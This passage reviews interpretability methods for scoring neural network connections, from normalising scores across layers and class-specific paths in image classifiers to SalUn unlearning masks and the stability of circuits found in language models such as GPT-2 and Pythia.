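The paper's remedy is to score each position separately. Since prompts differ in length, a language model first labels stretches of text by their role. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject, so their scores go into the same total. On a task where the model must complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Opposite effects can still cancel because the method adds signed scores within each stretch and averages them over examples.

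*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) computes two totals for each edge between subcomponents of a model. The first adds signed attributions over all examples and pairs of positions. The second does the same for the absolute value of the target's activation, to find strong links whose signed effects cancel. If a source adds 2 to a target of 5 on one example and −2 to a target of −5 on another, the first total is 0 and the second is 4. Effects can still cancel in the second total when a source strengthens its target on some examples and weakens it on others.

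The method also puts both totals on a common scale by dividing each by the source's total importance and by the typical size of the target's activation. A rarely active source can therefore score as highly as one that is always active.

### Comparing classes

To find connections that matter to boats in particular, one can use the score for "boat" alone, its margin over a rival class, or its share of the scores for all classes. Each of these rules ranks a different connection first here:

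| Connection | "Boat" | "Car" | "Train" | Margin over "car" | Share for "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 37% |
| D | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

Connection C has the highest score for "boat" but raises every logit. Connection E is perfectly specific but has almost no effect. Connection D does the most to decide between boats and cars, so the margin is usually the best guide to a particular decision. However, the margin depends on which class "boat" is compared with. When that class is "train", D's lead over C shrinks to 3 versus 2.

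Shares also fail when scores have different signs. Scores of 3, −2 and −0.5 add up to 0.5, so the first class would have a share of 600%. Taking absolute values keeps shares between 0 and 100% but discards the signs. Like the entropy ratio, a share needs a minimum score to keep very weak connections off the top of the list.

*READ* uses a related correction for video frames. A frame can get a high score because its signals are large, regardless of the class, so the method divides by a baseline to remove the part that any class would receive.

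### Ranking across layers

If the gradients in one layer are ten times as large as those in another, a single ranking of all connections will mostly list the first layer at the top. Normalising each layer separately puts them on a similar scale. A common method, which Molchanov and colleagues used in 2016, divides each score by the square root of the layer's sum of squared scores. Take two layers with three connections each:

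| | Raw scores | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.87, 0.48, 0.10 |
| Second layer | 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.44, 0.15 |

The connection with a raw score of 0.06 now ranks first. This is an improvement if the raw scores differed only because of an arbitrary scale, but if they accurately estimated each connection's effect on the logit, normalisation obscures how little the second layer matters.

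In the 2016 experiments, normalisation usually helped. Molchanov and colleagues compared rankings of feature maps with the true effects of removing them, using rank correlation over all layers:

| Network and data | Score | Raw | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | Activation times gradient | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, flowers | Activation times gradient | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Activation times gradient | 0.11 | 0.55 |
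| AlexNet, ImageNet | Weight size | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Normalisation probably helps partly by undoing the effect of averaging their gradient score over positions. The first-order effect of removing a feature map is the sum over positions, and maps in VGG-16's first layers have 256 times as many positions as maps in its last convolutional layers, so averaging shrinks the early scores far more. In the last row of the table, normalisation made the ranking worse, presumably because the raw weights reflected real differences between layers.

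This kind of normalisation doesn't remove the effect of layer size either. If all the scores in a layer are equal, each becomes 1 divided by the square root of the number of connections, which is 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 connections and 0.1 in a layer of 100.

Molchanov and colleagues (2019) drop the normalisation because it assumes that all layers are equally important. They found that it fails in networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer. Their newer score has a rank correlation of over 0.93 with the true effects in ResNets and DenseNets on ImageNet, without adjustment between layers. This result is a good reason to fix the score itself before rescaling it.

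Another option is to combine ranks instead of scores. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), which measures the influence of training examples, argues that when scores are averaged over layers, opposing scores cancel and large ones dominate. It instead ranks the training examples separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up the ranks. This limits the effect of outliers but ignores how far apart the scores are. For circuits, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

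### From connections to units

Many studies combine the scores of a unit's connections into one score for the unit. A unit with 1,000 connections that score 0.01 each has a sum of 10, while a unit with 10 connections that score 0.5 each has a sum of 5. The sum ranks the first unit higher, but the average and the maximum rank the second one higher. The average is suitable for comparing units with different numbers of connections. The sum is closer to the effect of removing the whole unit if the scores are signed.

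For squared scores, the result also depends on whether the scores are squared before or after they are added. A filter whose weights score 3, −3 and 1 has a squared sum of 1 and a sum of squares of 19. A filter with three scores of 1 has a squared sum of 9 and a sum of squares of 3, so the two methods rank the filters differently. In principle, the squared sum better estimates the effect of removing a filter, because it lets the weights' effects cancel as they would in the network. But Molchanov and colleagues found in 2019 that it had a very low correlation with true importance for large groups of weights, because average gradients tend to zero at the end of training. They generally use the sum of squares instead.

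The squared sum also fails when batch normalisation follows the filter, because the scores of the filter's weights then add up to zero. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this by placing a multiplier, set to 1, after the normalisation and using its score as the score for the whole filter.

### Summit's class graphs

*Summit*, an early system for turning such scores into a picture of a whole class, makes almost all of these choices at once. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. Its graphs link channels, which are units that apply the same filter at every position. To build the graph for one class, the system works as follows:

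1. For each image, it computes the map of signals that each channel sends to each channel in the next layer.
2. It reduces each map to its maximum.
3. For each receiving channel, it finds the five source channels with the highest maxima and adds 1 to the count of each link.
4. It adds up these counts over all images of the class.
5. It runs Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that finds important points in a graph, on the counts together with similar counts of highly active channels, and keeps the top channels in each layer.

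Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum over positions to measure how strongly a feature such as a dog's ear appears, rather than how many times. They also divided the channel counts in each layer by that layer's highest count. For the fish class tench, the resulting graph included a channel that responds to hands holding a fish, which suggests that the network partly relies on the people in the photographs.

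Counting makes the graph robust to extreme values but discards a lot of information. A source channel that ranks sixth on every image gets a count of 0, even if it is only slightly weaker than the fifth. Since the maximum favours positive signals, the graph also tends to miss channels that inhibit others. More importantly, the counts measure signals between neighbouring layers, not effects on the class logit. They depend on the class only through the choice of images, so a link may rank highly for tench because it is strong for most classes.

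### Recurring patterns instead of averages

Two methods from 2026 look for patterns that recur across examples, so a part of the network can stand out even if its average score is small. Spectral Circuit Analysis, from *Beyond Patching*, scores attention heads and the weight matrices of MLP blocks, and contribution decomposition scores channels, so neither method scores single connections.

Spectral Circuit Analysis starts with 100 prompts for a task and five paraphrases of each. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to every weight, averages it over the paraphrases, and stacks the 100 results into a matrix. In each layer, it then applies singular value decomposition separately to the gradients of the attention heads and to those of the MLP matrices, to find the main directions in which they vary. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the total squared size of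 the gradients. A unit's share is the sum of its squared entries in these directions, divided by its number of weights. The final score multiplies this share by a measure of how closely the whole group's gradients agree in direction.

Suppose a group has two units of one weight each, and two prompts give gradients of (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is zero, but singular value decomposition finds a single direction, (0.95, 0.32), and gives the units shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Both final scores are still 0, because the gradients point in opposite directions and the second factor, their agreement, is therefore 0. This factor is the same for the whole group, so it can't change the order within the group, but it can move the group to the bottom of the ranking. The shares also count every retained direction equally, even if one accounts for much more of the gradients than another.

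*Beyond Patching* tested the method on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small. The method ranked attention heads roughly as well as edge attribution patching, without needing a second, contrasting prompt. It clearly beat two simpler scores based on the size and the direction of the same gradients. When the task was to name a recipient, its top ten heads all belonged to a circuit of 26 heads that researchers had identified by hand. Over the full ranking, its average precision was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the patching methods. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, it did about as well as the patching methods on only six of the 12 tasks.

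The paper also checked how often the gradient of a single weight keeps its sign across the five paraphrases. The measure is 1 if all five signs agree and 0.6 if four do, and random signs would average 0.375. In GPT-2 small, the average over all weights ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the task. In Pythia-160M, about 80% of the weights were near 0.38, almost exactly chance. Rewording a prompt made the sign of the gradient unpredictable for most weights in that model, so a signed average over paraphrases would carry little information about them.

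Contribution decomposition works with signals instead of weights. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They summed each channel's contributions over positions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each example as a combination of a few learned patterns, to find groups of channels, which they call modes, that tend to contribute together.

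The contribution modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than single channels or modes learned from activations did, even though the autoencoder never saw the class labels. For the black widow spider, removing the 2% of channels with the most weight in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but not other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified suitable channels more reliably than activation modes. Contribution modes also did better than activation modes in a vision transformer, but removing channels worked less well there than in the convolutional networks.

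Melander and colleagues also separated positive from negative contributions before summing over positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, and this relationship weakened with depth. A signed sum over positions can therefore hide more of a channel's activity in early layers than in late ones. The modes have the same problem because the method learns them from signed sums over positions. The method also keeps only the positive totals, so it drops channels that mainly count against a class.

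## Whether different classes rely on different connections

Scoring connections for one class makes most sense if that class depends on connections that other classes hardly use. Each connection in the last layer leads to only one class unit, so classes don't share connections there, but they can in earlier layers. In the small network with hidden units A and B, all four connections from the inputs had relevance for both "boat" and "car", though in different amounts.

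Experiments on image classifiers suggest that different classes rely on partly different neurons and filters. There is less evidence about individual connections, and it is harder to interpret.

Many of these studies compare two sets by their Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This figure is hard to interpret without the value expected by chance. If two sets each contain a fraction d of all connections, chosen independently at random, they share on average d² of the connections and together cover 2d − d². The expected overlap is therefore about d/(2 − d), which is 0.05 when each set contains a tenth of the connections and 0.33 when each contains half.

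### Paths for each class

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the filters that matter to each class in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each filter by multiplying its average activation on images of the class by the size of the class logit's gradient with respect to that activation. They kept the top 10% of filters (52 of 512 per layer) in the last six convolutional layers and every filter in the earlier layers. Without retraining, the reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others.

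A small share of the later filters is therefore enough to recognise a class. But CIFAR-10 has nine images of other classes for each image of the chosen class, so about half of the accepted images belonged to other classes. Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as almost exclusive, but they give no figure for the overlap. They also don't test how well the filters kept for cats would recognise dogs.

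Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, select connections as well as neurons. Their effective path for one image starts at the unit of the predicted class. They rank the messages into that unit and keep the smallest set that adds up to at least half of the unit's input sum. If the messages are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 10 and the first two are enough. They then repeat this step for the source unit of each kept message, back to the first layer. The path for a class is the union of the paths for all its correctly classified training images.

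In LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, the paths for two digits overlapped by about 0.5 on average. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 0.35, and the pair 5 and 8 overlapped most, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues call 0.5 low and conclude that classes activate distinctive parts of the network, but the result is better evidence that classes share connections than that they use separate ones. If two paths are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that each shares two-thirds of its connections with the other. The paths for all ten digits together cover only 13.8% of LeNet's connections, so random paths of the same size as the digits' paths would overlap by 0.07 at most. Some of the overlap above that level is unsurprising, since connections from the blank edges of an image rarely join any path.

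They also merged the class paths of a ResNet-50 one at a time, and the merged path grew quickly over the first 50 ImageNet classes and more slowly after that. They attribute the early growth to differences between classes. But a merged path also grows when it includes more images of the same class, so this result needs to be compared with the growth from merging paths within a single class.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, provide such a comparison, though for neurons. They used layer-wise relevance propagation from the predicted class and kept the most relevant neurons in each layer, until their relevance exceeded a set share of the logit. They then measured the overlap between the paths of single images, with 100 images per class:

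| Network and data | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The paths clearly depend on the class, but they also share more neurons than chance would produce. In the CIFAR-10 network, a path contained 17.9% of a layer's neurons on average, and the overlap expected by chance between paths of that size is about 0.10. Silencing the neurons on an image's path changed the network's prediction every time, while silencing all the other neurons changed it for only 0.1% of images.

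Images of the same class can also use different paths. When Xie and colleagues divided the images of each digit into four clusters by their paths, the paths of different clusters of the same digit overlapped by 0.38, about as little as those of different digits. The clustering exaggerates the difference because it separates dissimilar paths. Still, a class average may combine connections that no single image uses together.

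### Paths that the original network did not use

Another way to find a path is to search for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's output. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed that such a set can include neurons that played no part in the original decision. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 from one neuron and −4 from another. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. If the search deletes the neuron that sends −4, the sum becomes 3 and the unit outputs 3. The pruned network may then reach the right answer through a unit that the full network did not use.

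An algorithm designed to demonstrate the problem repeatedly deletes the active neuron with the smallest estimated contribution and never deletes a silent one. In a test on a VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, it ran until 10% of the neurons remained, and about 69% of those had been silent in the full network. Distillation guided routing is an existing method that learns a multiplier for each neuron. When the multipliers started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it selected had been silent in the full network, but random starting values took it further from the original path.

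Two classes can therefore appear to have different paths because the search built a different substitute network for each. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their contribution in the full network, measured by activation times gradient or by integrated gradients, since both give silent neurons a score of 0. The three path methods described above also use signals from the full network, so they avoid this problem.

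### Masks trained without one class

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested individual weights. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and learned a probability of keeping each one, much as Concrete Ticket Search does. A penalty lowered these probabilities to remove unnecessary weights, and the final mask kept the weights with probabilities above 0.5.

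They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more that each left out one class. For the last layer, they always used the mask trained on all ten classes. The omitted class therefore kept its connections to its own output unit, and any loss of accuracy had to come from earlier layers.

In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60%, and in a ResNet-110 it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly, possibly because of noise in the mask training. This appears to be the best evidence that classes have their own weights before the last layer.

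The resulting mistakes suggest which features the classes share. Without the weights that seemed to matter only for airplanes, the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. Trucks and cars were also closely linked. The confusions were similar across architectures, so they probably reflect the images more than the network.

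Dropout made the networks more dependent on class-specific weights. Without dropout, the drop in accuracy on the omitted class was roughly 30 to 40% smaller. Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout makes a class less dependent on any single unit. Both results can be true if a class has many weights of its own but none of them is essential.

Learned masks can switch silent units on by deleting weights, which is the weakness that Khakzar and colleagues identified. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only about half of a network. Accuracy fell only a little in nearly all cases, so the masked layers still produced signals that the unmasked layers could use.

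A more serious problem is that the training may reward suppressing the omitted class. If the loss still includes all ten outputs, any probability the network gives to "airplane" counts as an error, because the training images no longer contain airplanes. Suppose a photograph of a bird gives logits of 3 for "bird" and 2 for "airplane", and one connection adds 0.5 to the first and 2 to the second. Deleting the connection lowers the loss over these two classes from 0.31 to 0.08, even though the connection supported the correct answer. The mask would delete the connection, which would then appear to matter only for airplanes. Leaving the "airplane" output out of the loss would remove this incentive.

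The masks are fairly stable. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks on the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the masks overlapped by 0.93 on average. This rules out randomness in training as the main explanation, but it does not show how much the masks would change with different images of the same classes.

Separate weights may still do the same job. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. The masks for the two sums shared few weights. In a recurrent network, deleting all the weights needed for one sum left accuracy on the other at 99% or more, so the network had learned addition twice. Two classes could likewise each have their own copy of the same feature detector. The amount of sharing also depends on network size, since networks too small for their task tend to share more weights.

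### Unlearning with selected or random weights

The unlearning method SalUn assumes that some weights are especially important to the class being forgotten. It averages the gradient of the loss over images of that class and selects the half of the weights whose average gradients are largest in absolute value. It then trains the network on wrong labels for that class and correct labels for the rest, changing only the selected weights. If the choice of weights matters, SalUn should remove more information about the class than the same training on a random half of the weights.

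Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, made this comparison with a ResNet-18, changing only which weights could be updated during training. They tested ten classes from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, with three random seeds for each class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0 whether they used SalUn's mask, a random mask or no mask.

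They then tried to recover the class from the last hidden layer. They averaged its activations over five images of the forgotten class, and classified other images by which class average they were closest to. The figures show the percentage of forgotten images that this attack recognised:

| Weights allowed to change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2 | 25.5 |
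| Random half | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| All | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Half with the highest Fisher information | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

A nonsignificant result in an ordinary test doesn't show that there is no difference, so Habbati and colleagues used a pair of one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. On CIFAR-10, SalUn, the random mask and unrestricted training differed by at most 0.6 points, and the tests ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in all three comparisons (p < 0.001). As in the shuffling experiments on pruning, the choice of individual weights made no measurable difference.

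The attack is uninformative on CIFAR-100, where even the retrained network gives the same result as SalUn, and the comparisons between these three conditions were inconclusive. Habbati and colleagues rely instead on a linear probe, which showed differences of at most 0.6 points. A 5-point margin is too wide for the probe because it covers almost the whole gap between SalUn (92.5% of forgotten images recognised) and retraining (87.4%). The small measured differences are therefore more convincing than the test result.

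The Fisher mask passed the equivalence test against SalUn on both datasets, but this adds little independent evidence because the two methods selected nearly the same weights. Their masks overlapped by 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100.

The method calls for random wrong labels, but the labels used may not have been random. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the network classified most images of each forgotten class as the next class in the dataset's numbering. It labeled airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and trucks, the last class, as airplanes. Most of the CIFAR-100 classes show the same shift. The agreement between masks looks more like the result of training with every label moved up by one than of the geometry of the learned features, which is Habbati and colleagues' explanation. The comparison between masks is still fair, since they would all share this flaw. However,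 giving a whole class the same wrong label may have kept its images close together in the hidden layers, which would make the class easier to recover under every mask.

### Gradient concentration in the late layers

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to where the gradients are concentrated. A ResNet-18 has four main blocks of layers. Before any masking, the last two blocks and the output layer accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient of the loss on the forgotten class on CIFAR-10, and about 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that every mask therefore changes the same late part of the network.

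The size of these layers could explain most of the 92%. The share of each block that the masks keep implies that the last two blocks and the output layer contain about 94% of the weights. A gradient spread evenly over all the weights would put 94% of its squared size there, slightly more than the measured value. The last block and the output layer do have somewhat more than their share, with about 83% of the squared gradient and 75% of the weights. But SalUn's mask keeps a larger share of the early layers, with 67% of the weights in the first block and only 48% in the last.

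On CIFAR-10, about 95% of the squared size of the remaining classes' gradients is in the same layers, so the pattern is not specific to the forgotten class either.

Habbati and colleagues also found that unlearning does not require changing the late layers. They froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the other 24.8% of the weights, and accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%. The linear probe recognised almost as many forgotten images as after SalUn (96.8% against 98.0% on CIFAR-10). On CIFAR-100, however, the attack based on class averages recognised 59.0%, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. The location of the trained weights can therefore affect the result, even though training a random half instead of SalUn's half does not.

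### What the mask overlap means

Habbati and colleagues also conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights for every class, but their CIFAR-10 masks for different forgotten classes share only slightly more weights than expected by chance. The masks had an average overlap of 0.397, while independent masks that each contain half of the weights would overlap by 0.333. This means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance.

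Their "specificity index" makes the result easy to misread. It is the overlap above chance divided by the largest possible overlap above chance:

(0.397 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.096

The index is 0 for independent masks and 1 for identical ones, so it rises as the masks share more. They take the low value as a sign that the masks are hardly specific to a class, but it directly shows that the masks have little in common beyond chance.

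Some of the small excess may not reflect shared function. The masks keep a larger proportion of the weights in some layers than in others, which alone raises the expected overlap to about 0.34. They also select weights by their sensitivity, so an incoming weight that scores highly only because of its unit's arbitrary scale will tend to enter the masks of many classes.

Low overlap could mean that each class has its own weights, or that the masks are mostly noise. Noise is plausible because a few difficult images may dominate the loss gradient. Comparing masks from two separate halves of the same class would help settle the question. An overlap of about 0.4 would mean that the differences between classes are no larger than those between samples of one class, while an overlap of 0.8 would mean that the masks contain a good deal of information about the class. Habbati and colleagues do not report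 this control.

The closest comparison uses the same images with scrambled labels. The resulting masks overlapped the originals by 0.674, so they shared about 80% of their weights. The choice of images clearly matters more than the labels, but because both masks use the same images, we can't tell whether the overlap comes from features of the class or peculiarities of the sample. SalUn's masks were also compared with random ones, and the overlap was almost exactly at chance. Any fixed mask would give that result, including a perfectly class-specific one.

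It is also unclear whether the masks for different classes came from the same network. Habbati and colleagues trained a separate original network for each forgotten class. If they compared masks across these networks, the overlap should be low, because a weight in one network generally has no counterpart in the same position in another. Masks from the remaining classes overlapped the forgotten class's mask by nearly the same amount, 0.395, but the same-class control is still needed.

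### From half of the weights to a single one

Even a clear result for half of the weights might not apply to the single weight with the highest score. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so SalUn leaves more than 5 million free to change, and the network can probably learn the new labels in many different ways. Editing one weight doesn't allow that flexibility.

A half-size mask also doesn't distinguish its highest-scoring weight from one that barely qualified. Suppose four weights score 100, 5, 4 and 3 for cats, and 6, 5, 4 and 3 for dogs. The masks for the two classes are identical, since both keep the first two weights, but the first weight is far more important for cats. Conversely, the masks can differ when two classes have the same top weight and differ only among the millions of weights with middling scores. Habbati and colleagues tried masks with as few as 10% of the weights,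 which is still about a million, on three classes per dataset. They found no consistent advantage for SalUn.

The gap is widest in the last layer, where Hakemi and colleagues look for the single connection to edit. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask keeps 99% of the weights in that layer, whichever class is being forgotten, so it gives almost no information about which weight ranks first.

Comparing much smaller sets would be more informative. Two random sets of 100 weights from this network would share only about 0.001 weights on average, so even a few shared weights would stand out. Researchers could compare the top 1, 10 and 100 weights between different classes and between two halves of one class. They would still have to delete these weights and measure the effect on each class separately to find out whether the classes depend on them.

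## How much connection scores vary with the data and the method

Two rankings of connections can differ because they concern different classes or because they come from different examples. The comparison of SalUn's masks could not separate these explanations, since it included no masks from two samples of the same class. Researchers have made such comparisons for edges in language models and found that the top-ranked edges often change considerably with the sample, the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method, yet different sets of edges often work equally well. Few studies have directly measured this variation for single weights in trained image classifiers.

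### Sampling variance, approximation error and selection instability

Suppose an edge has these effects on three prompts:

| | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Second prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Third prompt | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.5 | 1 |

The exact effect differs between prompts, so its average depends on which prompts the researchers happen to use. This is sampling variance, and it shrinks with more data. The standard error, which measures how much an average typically varies from sample to sample, is

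SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation over prompts and n is the number of prompts. With a standard deviation of 2, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.2, or 5% of the mean.

More data does not remove approximation error. The gradient estimates above are too low by 3 on average, and they still would be with a million similar prompts. A stable score can also be wrong, such as the gradient score of 0 for a connection into a saturated ReLU unit.

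The edges selected for a circuit can change from sample to sample even when their scores are accurate. If two edges have true average effects of 5.00 and 4.98, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.05 (about 1%), the weaker edge ranks first in about 39% of samples. Two samples can therefore produce different circuits when there is room for only one of the edges.

### Exact effects and their estimates

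In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the exact effects vary by patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately for each input. The tasks were naming a recipient and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When the effect was estimated from gradients with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

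The estimates tended to have smaller means and smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but the means shrank more, as in the table above. Part of the apparent noise therefore comes from underestimating the average effect.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding stable circuits from a finite sample is statistically precarious. Larger samples reduce the uncertainty. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. This precision is enough to distinguish a strong edge from a negligible one, but not to reliably rank edges near the cutoff.

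### Overlap between circuits from resampled data

To see how this variation affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They repeated this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases, with large differences between models and tasks:

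| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Recipient | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Recipient | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small | Recipient | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
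| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

In the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect overlap in the last row carries less weight because that circuit has only one edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a bootstrap overlap above 0.8 to call a circuit stable, and only this one-edge circuit meets that threshold.

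The bootstrap gave much lower overlaps than new datasets did, which is odd because it is meant to imitate drawing new data. Something else probably differed between the experiments, such as the number of examples or the size of the circuits. The error rates also suggest this. For Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the circuit and the full model gave different answers on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with new datasets. The figures therefore don't show that circuits are more robust to new prompts than to resampling.

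Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit even more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, measuring each circuit's overlap with the median circuit. For the later-year task, the median circuit had 28 edges. A version that combined scores by their median and used a different replacement signal selected 10 edges, only 3 of which were in the median circuit (an overlap of 0.086). For the recipient task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of 9 and 6 edges that shared one edge. The verb-agreement circuits were more stable, with overlaps from 0.53 to 1.

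A low Jaccard overlap can also reflect a difference in size alone. Another version selected 16 edges for the later-year task and had an overlap of 0.571 with the median circuit. This equals 16/28, so all 16 edges were among the median circuit's 28, and the two methods differed only in how many edges they kept. The recipient circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they barely work, their instability is weak evidence about the edges a working circuit would need.

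The selections were still far from random. In 330 circuits found for the later-year task with many combinations of settings, only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 possible edges appeared. (This count treats a head's different kinds of input as separate edges.) Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, including the edge from one late MLP block to the output, which appeared in 91.5%. Many others appeared under only some settings.

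### Different wording, different circuits

Wu and colleagues studied resampling separately for each prompt template, a fixed sentence pattern with interchangeable words. For two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a full dataset of about 10,000 per task and compared all six pairs of the resulting circuits. Circuits found with conductance, the refined version of integrated gradients, overlapped at least about as much as those found with the original. A better scoring method can therefore reduce instability without more data.

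Differences between templates were harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the verb-agreement templates fell into two groups whose circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. If an edge has an effect of 6 in one group and 0 in the other, an equal mixture of prompts gives an average of 3. More prompts would make this average more precise, but it would still not match the effect in either group.

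Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Low overlap alone does not prove that the model handles the templates differently, but in one of their examples the difference affected behaviour. They used one sentence to find a circuit that should encourage plural verbs, but patching the same circuit in another sentence made the model more likely to choose a singular verb.

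They then tested whether training a model with few nonzero weights forces it to use one circuit for all templates. They used the weight-sparse transformers that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trained on Python code, with two tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for the two different tasks, to a similar extent. The sparser models may reuse more of the same parts for everything, so there is no clear evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

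Faithfulness scores also vary between prompts, partly because of how researchers calculate them. The usual score divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's change. If the full model's change is 0.01 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 0.21 and 0.5, the scores are 21 and 0.5. The first prompt looks far worse, even though the circuit misses the full model's change by only 0.20 on that prompt and by 0.50 on the second. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores in real models usually came from prompts on which the full model's change was close to zero.

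### Different edges, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence that low overlap between circuits need not mean different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the input is five tokens, a target, ten other tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

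In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from separate samples of the same band overlapped by 0.385, only slightly more than the average overlap of 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample from the same band was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample.

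Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions, added them to the edges common to all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition in which the edges had appeared. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

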